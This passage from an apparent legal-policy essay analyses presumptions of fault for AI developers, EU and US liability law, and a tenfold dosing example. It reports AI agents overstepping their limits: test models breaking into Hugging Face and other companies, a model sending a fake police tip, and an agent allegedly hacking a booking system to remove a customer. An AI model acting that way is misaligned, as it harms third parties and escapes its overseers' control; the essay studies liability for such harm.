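A legislature that wanted to presume a general-purpose developer's fault would have to write much of the rule from scratch, starting with the facts that trigger the presumption. Injury alone would not be enough, because a credit applicant could then invoke the presumption after any refusal. In the dosing case, a better trigger would be proof that the model received correct information, that it gave an answer any pharmacist would recognise as wrong, and that the answer led to the injury. The patient could prove all of this from the clinic's and the firm's records without knowing how the developer built the model.

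The statute would also have to specify what kind of fault the court presumes, because the patient would still have to prove factual cause. If the court presumes only that the developer was careless in some unspecified way, the patient has no particular breach to connect to the overdose. The developer could accept that it was careless and still win, because nobody can say whether an unidentified precaution would have helped. The statute could solve this problem by presuming that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the wrong answer. Hacker avoids it by presuming causation along with fault.

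The statute should state that the developer must prove it took reasonable care. Otherwise, an engineer's sworn statement might be enough to rebut the presumption. A federal statute could settle this for federal claims. But most injury claims arise under state law, which governs the effect of a presumption on those claims even in federal court (Federal Rule of Evidence 302), so state legislatures could give the same words different effects.

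The main exceptions should be for cases where the developer had lost control of the model. If the firm had downloaded the weights and retrained the model, or a user had deliberately defeated its safeguards, the patient should have to prove in the ordinary way that the developer was careless. Hacker also proposes safe harbours, which protect a defendant that meets a set standard, and wants legislators to define them in numbers as far as possible. For example, a developer might be safe if its model made tenfold errors in fewer than one in 100,000 dose calculations on an approved test. Developers would then know what they had to do, but the safe harbour would also protect a developer that passed the test and then ignored complaints from clinics, unless the protection lapsed once the developer learned of a problem.

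Developers should not be allowed to argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a state bill, warns that AI systems can behave in ways their developers don't foresee, and that courts may then struggle to apply ideas like foreseeability and blame. The bill, which became law in October 2025, bars defendants from making this argument but does not change the burden of proof. If a rule like this were combined with a presumption of fault, a developer whose model multiplied a dose by ten could not rebut the presumption simply by saying that nobody told the model to do so.

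### How the developer could rebut the presumption

Suppose the patient in the dosing example proves that the clinician typed the right details, the firm's software passed on the right concentration, and the model answered "50 milligrams". Those facts trigger the presumption, so the developer has to prove that it took reasonable care to guard against this kind of error.

The developer might first argue that it had no reason to expect anyone to use the model for dosing. Terms of use that forbid medical dosing would help, but only if the developer enforced them. If its sales team knew what the firm was building, or its usage data showed thousands of dose calculations a day, the court would probably expect the developer to have tested the model for that use or stopped the firm.

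The developer would also need dated records showing that, before release, it tested this version of the model on realistic patient charts and checked the answers. A high score on a general mathematics exam would be weak evidence of safe dosing, because a model can solve hard equations and still misread a drug concentration. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its true error rate is, with about 95 percent confidence, below 3/*n*. So 100 clean tests rule out only an error rate above roughly 3 percent, or up to 30,000 wrong doses in a million, which is hardly enough for a developer that expects heavy medical use. With 30,000 clean tests, the figure falls to about 100 in a million.

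Tests often find errors, so a developer doesn't need a perfect result to show that it was careful, but it does need to show how it responded. If it found six tenfold errors in 30,000 charts, retrained the model, got the number down to one, and could not remove the last one at a reasonable cost, that would be good evidence of care. If it found the same six errors and released the model unchanged, with no record of why, it would itself have supplied the evidence for the patient's case. The court would also ask how the developer responded to complaints after release. If three clinics had reported decimal errors in March and the overdose happened in September, the developer would have to explain what it did about the reports in those six months.

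A warning would count in the developer's favor if it was specific and reached someone who could act on it. The firm can't do anything useful with "AI can make mistakes." A much better warning would be a notice in the technical documentation that the model occasionally gives doses ten times too high, with an instruction to set a hard limit for each drug. It would not need to reach the patient directly. American courts often accept a prescription drug maker's warning to the doctor in place of one to the patient, and the developer could argue by analogy that warning the firm was enough. But a warning would not excuse the developer from making a cheap fix, since courts generally don't treat warnings as a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

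A developer that can show the 30,000 charts, the retraining and the specific warning should win. The patient would then seek compensation from the firm, which received the warning and set no limit. A mathematics score and a general disclaimer should not be enough to clear a developer, even if all its competitors did the same. The German vaccine maker lost when it relied on ordinary industry practice.

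### Does one wrong answer suggest carelessness?

The obvious objection is that a general-purpose model answers millions of questions for many kinds of users, so some answers will be badly wrong however careful the developer was. The fault may also be someone else's. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility can be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed an agent, and the user. A presumption triggered by harm alone would therefore often be wrong.

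That is true, but a presumption can start from a false assumption and still produce fewer mistakes than the ordinary rule. Take the earlier example of 100 tenfold dosing errors, of which reasonable testing would have prevented 30. Assume that careless developers built the systems that made those 30 errors, that careful developers built the systems that made the other 70, and that each error led to a lawsuit. Suppose that under the ordinary rule, patients have enough evidence to prove carelessness in only 6 of the 30 cases, and that under a presumption, careless developers still rebut it in 6 of the 30. Which rule makes fewer mistakes then depends on how many of the other 70 cases end with the careful developer clearing itself.

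| Rule | Careful developers who pay | Careless developers who escape | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient must prove carelessness | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Presumption, and 90% of careful developers rebut it | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Presumption, and 50% of careful developers rebut it | 35 | 6 | 41 |

If holding a careful developer liable is as bad as letting a careless one off, the presumption does better than no presumption as long as at least about three-quarters of careful developers can rebut it. What they must show to rebut it therefore matters a great deal. Most could produce test records and responses to complaints, but a rule that required them to explain why the system gave a wrong answer would mostly punish careful companies.

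The presumption can also produce more wrong results than the ordinary rule. If carelessness caused only 10 of the 100 errors and the other proportions stayed the same, the ordinary rule would produce 8 wrong results and the presumption 11, even if 90 percent of careful developers cleared themselves. So the objection succeeds against a presumption that applies to every wrong answer. It is less convincing if the patient must first show something that makes carelessness more likely, such as that the model repeats the error on the same chart while comparable models get it right.

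Having many users can also count against the developer. If a model makes one tenfold error in every million answers, each clinic that sees one will probably blame bad luck. A developer that receives reports from all the clinics can see the pattern, so it has less excuse for missing it.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

The objection is weakest when the developer was the only one using the model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed security breaches that their own models had caused, with Anthropic's disclosure coming soon after OpenAI's, according to CFO Dive. Resistbot's petition to Congress, *Pass Federal AI Liability Law to Hold Companies Accountable for AI Hacks*, says that an unreleased OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and that an Anthropic model breached three other companies, which it does not name. It also says that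 both developers had switched off safeguards for testing and that Anthropic took months to discover the breaches. Because these details come from an advocate, they need more caution than the fact that both companies disclosed breaches.

These incidents are the clearest candidates for a presumption of fault. No software firm had built a product on the models, and no outside customer had given them instructions. The developers chose the tests and controlled the systems that ran them. The victims had no part in the testing and could not find out how the developers had tried to contain it. They were in much the same position as the unconscious patient in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, except that each had only one obvious defendant.

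A break-in is also stronger evidence of fault than a wrong dose is. Language models are known to give wrong answers sometimes. But a developer that tests a model's ability to act on its own is supposed to keep the test away from other people's systems, so a break-in suggests that the containment was faulty. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model might defeat precautions that competent engineers had good reason to trust, particularly if no earlier model had been able to do so.

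Researchers may need to switch off the safeguards to find out what a model can do without them, so the petition's author goes too far in regarding this as negligence in itself. Fault should depend instead on what the developer put in their place. To rebut a presumption, it could show that it had isolated the test, watched the model's activity as it happened, stopped it promptly and told the victims. If Anthropic really did take months to notice, it would struggle to prove that its monitoring was adequate.

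Existing law gives the victims little certainty. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that the law has not settled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm. Stanciuc notes that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". A presumption of negligence would remove the need to prove that anyone meant to break in, because liability would depend on whether the developer was careful.

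The presumption would not remove every obstacle to recovering damages. American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach, when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Even with the presumption, Hugging Face could recover very little unless the legislature also allowed claims for such losses. Some incidents may not produce a compensable loss at all. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for those that did not, but such a warning does not give a victim a right to damages.

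A legislature could begin with a narrow rule for these cases. If a developer's agent entered another organisation's systems without permission during the developer's own tests, the developer would have to pay for the losses unless it proved that its containment and monitoring were reasonable. The victim would need to prove only that the entry happened, that the developer's agent was responsible, and how much the entry cost.

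## The European approach of disclosure and conditional presumptions

European lawmakers have mostly preferred a more cautious approach than a general presumption of fault. It helps claimants get evidence from the company, and it makes courts presume an unproven part of the claim only under set conditions. The European Commission proposed two directives based on this approach in September 2022. The AI Liability Directive, which covered claims that someone was careless, never became law. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers claims that a product was defective, became law, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Directives generally don't bind companies directly, so each member state has to write them into its own law.

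### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* reproduces the nine articles of the proposed directive. Article 1 limited the directive to fault-based claims outside contract law and left each country's definition of fault unchanged. Article 2 defined those claims as claims for damage caused by an AI system's output, or by its failure to produce an output when it should have. Any victim, including a company, could use the directive for any kind of damage that national law compensates.

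Under Article 3, a court could order the provider of a high-risk AI system, or a business using one, to disclose evidence about the system. The claimant first had to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. Someone who had not yet sued could also apply if they had asked the company for the evidence and it had refused. The court could also order the company to preserve evidence, which would have helped the dosing patient if the developer was about to retire the model. Courts had to limit these orders to what was necessary and proportionate, and could protect trade secrets.

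In the dosing case, the software firm would probably have been the provider of the high-risk system, because it built the dosing assistant. Article 3 might not have covered the developer of the general-purpose model at all. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains that claimants could not direct requests to parties with no obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety.

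If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court had to presume that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was supposed to prove. For example, if the firm refused to hand over its accuracy tests, the court would presume that it had failed in its duty to make the assistant accurate, unless the firm proved otherwise. The court would not presume that the firm had ignored complaints. This was the only presumption of fault in the proposal, and a defendant could avoid it by obeying the order.

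Article 4 presumed causation. More precisely, it presumed the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, if three conditions held:

- The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
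- The claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

For example, the patient might prove that the firm never checked whether its assistant was accurate enough for dosing, and that the clinic gave 50 milligrams because the assistant recommended it. If the failure to check had probably affected the recommendation, the court would presume that it led to the wrong figure. The firm could rebut this with logs showing that the clinician had mistyped the patient's details. But Article 4 would not help a patient who knew only that the answer was wrong and could not prove what anyone had failed to do.

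The remaining paragraphs of Article 4 narrowed the presumption. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could rely only on breaches of the AI Act's rules on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and the duty to correct or recall a faulty system. A claimant suing a business that used the system, such as the clinic, had to show that it had ignored the instructions or entered irrelevant data. The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove causation. For other systems, it applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. People using AI privately were mostly exempt.

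Article 5 required the Commission to review the law after five years and consider strict liability and compulsory insurance. Articles 6 to 9 covered group claims and formalities.

The proposal was narrower than people often suggest. The Parliament Magazine's *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, an opinion piece supporting the proposal, refers to "rebuttable presumptions of fault", but that phrase describes only the penalty for withholding evidence. The European Commission wrote that the claimant had to prove fault, and that it had avoided reversing the burden of proof because higher liability risks might hamper innovation. In the Commission's public consultation, which drew 233 responses, consumer organisations and academics had strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while businesses had warned against a complete shift of the burden. The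 European Parliament had asked for more in its 2020 resolution than the Commission proposed.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. In its work programme, it gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and left open whether it would try another approach, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025). The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

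Some suspected American pressure, because the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that this may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's internal market committee considered the law "premature and unnecessary" and called for its rejection. Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but met "big reluctance" from national governments. The Commission's official reason therefore seems largely true, though it also fitted a wider drive to simplify EU law.

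The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted on 3 December 2025 not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The surviving law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive and imposes strict liability for defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

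Under the directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether the customer installs it or reaches it over the internet. This only partly settles a question that American courts are still arguing about, because the directive's recitals (the numbered explanations before its articles) exclude information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), the CJEU had already refused to treat a newspaper as defective after a health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A developer might compare "50 milligrams" to that misprint, but the comparison is weak because a columnist wrote the horseradish advice while software calculated the dose, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage through its execution.

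The directive covers products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this cutoff from 9 December. Older models stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update may make one count as a new product.

The software firm is liable as the manufacturer of the dosing assistant, including for defects in the model it built in. The developer is liable as the manufacturer of a component if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If the firm had used a free, open-source model that its author supplied outside any commercial activity, the author would not be liable, but the firm still would be.

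### Disclosure under Article 9

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. As in the withdrawn proposal, the court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. According to the recitals, the defendant may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying existing evidence, so a developer could not comply with such an order by giving the patient a mass of raw logs.

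Article 9 is broader than the withdrawn rule because it isn't confined to high-risk AI, and the patient can use it against the developer as well as the firm. It is weaker in other ways. It binds only the parties to the lawsuit, gives no right to evidence before suing, and doesn't let courts order the preservation of evidence, so the patient would depend on national law for those. Defendants can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

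### What the court must presume under Article 10

Article 10 starts with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then sets out five situations in which the court must presume a defect, causation or both. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9. This presumption covers the whole question of defect, whereas the withdrawn proposal would have presumed only the breach of duty to which the missing evidence related.

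The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk that led to the damage. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks the logging the law requires. So if the firm was legally required to build in logs and did not, the missing evidence could help the patient's claim instead of defeating it. But parts of the AI Act are not yet in force, and a claimant can't rely on a breach of those parts until they are.

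Courts must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes. The presumption is easier to apply to a delivery robot that drives into a wall than to a chatbot's fluent but wrong answer.

Once the claimant has proved the defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage typically results from such a defect. If the patient proved that the assistant tended to recommend overdoses, an injury typical of an overdose would probably qualify.

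Article 10(4) is the most important rule for AI. It applies if, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or causation, particularly because the case is technically or scientifically complex. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and say that a claimant should not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. Recital 48 describes the aim as easing the claimant's task "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof".

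How much Article 10(4) helps the patient depends on the country. Suppose the logs are incomplete, and the expert evidence suggests a 60 percent chance that the model misplaced the decimal point, a 15 percent chance that the firm's software caused the error and a 25 percent chance that the clinician mistyped something. Many European courts require a high degree of probability, so the patient would ordinarily lose against the developer. Under Article 10(4), 60 percent could well be enough, though the directive sets no figure for "likely". The patient has a stronger claim against the firm, which answers for both its software and the model, a combined 75 percent. An American court would already accept 60 percent as proof, so copying Article 10(4) into American law would change much less.

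The claimant still has a good deal to prove. If the evidence pointed equally to the model and the clinician, the patient would lose against the developer, because neither would be the more likely cause. The developer would lose the same case under a full reversal of the burden of proof.

### Two rulings that prepared the way

The CJEU had begun to make claims under the 1985 directive easier to prove. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a manufacturer had discovered that a component in some of its pacemakers could degrade and drain the battery early. Surgeons replaced two patients' pacemakers, and the insurer that paid for their care sued for the cost, although nobody had shown that those two devices had the fault. The CJEU held that if products in the same series have a potential defect, a court may treat each of them as defective. It stressed that patients are entitled to expect a high level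 of safety from a device on which their lives may depend.

The new directive's recitals repeat a version of this rule. It suits software well because all copies of a model version have identical weights, whereas pacemakers from the same production line can differ. If a patient in Lyon proved that a certain version was defective for dosing, a patient in Hamburg who had used the same version could rely on the finding. The developer would answer that a different firm had given the model different instructions, which might be a valid defense if the instructions affected the error.

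In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a Frenchman had developed multiple sclerosis soon after receiving a hepatitis B vaccine, and medical research neither established nor ruled out a link. The CJEU allowed national courts to infer both a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing of the illness, the absence of any family history and a significant number of similar reports. But it did not allow a rule that treated causation as proven whenever certain facts were present, because that would have shifted the burden of proof, which the 1985 directive placed on the claimant.

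For the dosing patient, the equivalent evidence would be complaints from other clinics, repeated tests that produce the same error, and records showing that the clinician typed the right details. Article 10(4) goes beyond *Sanofi Pasteur* because a court must now presume the missing element once the article's conditions are met. Consistent with that ruling, the judge must still weigh all the circumstances before deciding whether a defect is likely.

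### The defences in Article 11

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, and a distributor can do so by proving that it never supplied the product. A company can also escape liability by proving that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. Someone who modified a product can do so by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect.

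Manufacturers can also argue that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product, but Article 11(2) largely removes this defence for AI. The defence does not apply if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its model and can change it at any time therefore remains responsible for defects that later updates introduce.

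The maker of a component has its own defence if the finished product's defect results from that product's design or from the instructions its manufacturer gave. In the dosing case, the developer would use this defence, arguing that the firm should have built in a dose ceiling. The argument could succeed if the model worked as documented and the firm used it badly, but it is less convincing if the model misread the chart.

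The most contested defence is the development-risk defence, under which a company is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer can't rely on its own company's ignorance of the problem. If a product stays under the manufacturer's control after release, knowledge that becomes available during that time also counts.

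Decimal errors in language models are well known, and a test on enough charts would probably have revealed this one, so the defence should fail in the dosing case. The defence could matter more for behaviour that no researcher had seen before. Even then, a claimant could cite the recital on products that can learn, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. It's unclear how courts will reconcile the recital with the defence.

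Member states can keep existing rules that exclude the development-risk defence, and can exclude it for particular kinds of product in the public interest. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026), Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden have chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

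### The tenfold dose under the directive

Suppose the overdose happens in a country that has adopted the new rules, and both the model and the assistant went on sale after the rules took effect. The patient starts with the medical chart, the clinic's order and an expert's opinion on the right dose. This evidence should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order the firm and the developer to disclose their logs and test results.

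If the logs show that the clinician entered the right details, the patient has a strong case against the firm. The firm sold the assistant to calculate doses, and a tenfold error in ordinary use looks like an obvious malfunction. The firm cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, and the clinician's failure to catch the error does not reduce what the firm owes the patient.

The claim against the developer requires proof that the model itself was defective, and the developer will argue that the public doesn't expect a general-purpose model to be right every time. The patient would probably need to rely on the presumption in Article 10(4), using repeated tests of the same version to show that a defect was likely. If the developer had marketed the model for medical use, people would be entitled to expect more of it.

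Good test records, retraining and a specific warning to the firm should clear the developer under a presumption of fault. They might not under the directive, because care is not a defence and, according to its recitals, warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The records would help only as far as they showed that the model was as safe as people were entitled to expect. So the patient has more to prove at first than under a presumption of fault, but the developer may then find it harder to avoid liability.

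### Losses that the directive excludes

The patient could recover medical bills and lost earnings. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive also covers death, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for such purposes.

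Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the clinic could not use it to recover the cost of investigating the overdose, and Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in by another company's agent. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not by themselves support a claim. If a biased model wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would have to rely on another law and, in many cases, prove fault without the help that the AI Liability Directive would have given.

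### Which countries are ready

By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

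A patient in a country that misses the deadline can't sue a private company directly under the directive. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite that law.

The national versions also differ, even though the directive generally forbids rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make Article 10(4) easier to invoke. Denmark wants to keep a rule under which distributors must disprove their own fault once the claimant has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link. This rule reverses the burden of proof on fault, but it applies to distributors, not to the product's developer. It may also conflict with the directive.

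### The dispute over reviving AI liability rules

Some members of the European Parliament have continued to oppose the withdrawal. Axel Voss, a German conservative, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, wrote to the Commission asking for an updated proposal, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The issue came up in the full Parliament on 22 October 2026, during a debate on global AI governance.

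The Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In an earlier interview, Benifei argued that fines under the AI Act may punish a company without compensating its victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove, according to Soares.

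Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. She said the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet if they wanted more regulation while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Síkela, for the Commission, said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover parts of the problem.

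Síkela's answer is better than Kokalari's, because the Product Liability Directive provides compensation and the AI Act doesn't. The directive also weakens the comparison with the phone charger, since a person injured by defective software will soon have much the same claim as one injured by a defective charger. But it leaves a gap in testing, which van Sparrentak wants covered. If an unreleased model breaks into a company's systems during a test, the company can't claim under the directive because it isn't a natural person, and the developer can also argue that it never put the model on the market or into service. Reviving the 2022 text would only partly close that gap. It would have allowed companies to claim, but they would still have had to prove the developer's fault, and Article 3 would have given them no right to evidence unless the model counted as high-risk.

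## The case for leaving the burden of proof on the injured person

Some lawyers, business groups and officials see no need for a special presumption against AI developers. They think anyone who accuses a company of carelessness should have to prove it, as in any other negligence claim. If a court makes a careful developer pay because the evidence was inconclusive, it moves the loss from one blameless party to another.

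Supporters of leaving the burden of proof on the injured person also argue that negligence law already gives developers a reason to be careful. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

### Proving care before anyone has settled the standard

In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient has to identify only one reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If the developer must instead disprove negligence, it has to defend every precaution it did not take. The patient's expert already knows which error occurred and can easily think of a test that would have caught it. If the expert names ten omissions and the developer has an independent 95 percent chance of justifying each one, its chance of justifying all ten is only about 60 percent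 (0.95¹⁰).

Clear standards would help developers, who could show that they had met them. But Calo notes that norms about reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, and mentions this as a difficulty for claimants, who have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Unsettled standards make proof harder for whichever side carries the burden, so they are a better argument for writing standards than for keeping the ordinary rule.

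Some standards may come from the industry. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced that AI executives had signed a document setting out "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", which suggests it creates no legal duty. But American courts often accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so both claimants and developers could cite the document.

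### Settlements for weak claims

A presumption could also make careful developers pay to avoid a trial. Suppose the patient in the dosing case can trigger the presumption for $60,000, and the developer must spend $400,000 to rebut it. The developer was careful and has a 90 percent chance of winning. A trial over $1,000,000 would still cost it $500,000 on average, because it would spend $400,000 on its defense and face a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000,000. The patient would gain only $40,000 on average, so any settlement between $40,000 and $500,000 would leave both sides better off than a trial.

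Under the ordinary rule, the same patient might have to spend $300,000 for a 5 percent chance of winning, which is worth $50,000. The patient would have no reason to go to trial, and the developer would have little reason to offer much to settle.

This argument is weaker when many people sue over the same model. The developer can use the same test records against all of them, and paying the first claimant would encourage others, so it has good reason to fight the claims. Weak claims can also lead to settlements under the ordinary rule, because disclosure forces the developer to carry out an expensive search of its own files.

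### Harm that begins with a deployer or user

The developer may also be the wrong party to suspect first. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. If it had succeeded, a presumption triggered by harm alone would have required the developer to prove it was not at fault, even though a criminal had chosen the target.

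In other cases, the user's part is much smaller. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. His request started this, but if he asked only for a place in the class, the method the agent used reflects its design more than his conduct.

Deployers' choices can also contribute to harm. In the dosing case, the software firm chose to sell its assistant without a dose ceiling. Defenders of the ordinary rule would require the patient to show which party's choice was careless before any party is liable.

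### The Trump administration's reliance on existing law

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent also ruled out a government "liability shield" for AI companies and said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Like Bessent, David Sacks prefers existing law to new rules. Trump has gone further, saying that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to Eastland.

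Bessent's statement, taken literally, describes strict liability. But the existing law the administration wants to rely on usually requires the victim to prove negligence or a defect. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Justice Department prosecutors would face a heavier burden than a private claimant because they must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

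Legal experts told Eastland that the federal government may find today's cybersecurity and product liability law too weak to deal with harm caused by AI agents. It is also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has more confidence in the courts. Roll Call reports that he told senators the common law is flexible enough to deal with new situations, and that state tort law could provide a basis for holding AI companies accountable. But he told Liu's publication, Tech Policy Press, to expect "a lot of confusing case law" and said clearer legislation would be preferable.

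One suit is already testing existing law. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company violated the state's computer-access law. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission. It isn't asking for damages, so the case may not settle who must compensate a victim, even if the group wins.

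### What claimants would have to prove under the Senate proposals

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it".

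The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley proposed with Senator Chris Murphy, bases liability on fault, although his slogan also sounds like strict liability. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the main federal hacking law. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

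Graham reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill. Under the bill, a victim such as Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable, which is close to an ordinary negligence claim. The victim would mainly benefit from no longer having to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026),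 the senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

The developer would therefore have to demonstrate its care to a regulator, possibly before anyone was hurt, rather than to an injured person in court. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue for a breach of the duty, or who would have to prove what. The dosing patient might gain nothing from a duty that covers only catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state AI laws and, depending on its wording, might stop states from adopting their own presumption of fault.

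Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a broader draft, the Trump America AI Act, in March. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would allow claims against developers in negligence, strict liability and warranty. Claimants would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". That would remove one difficult part of a design claim, whereas Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make fault irrelevant.

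### California's ban on blaming the AI

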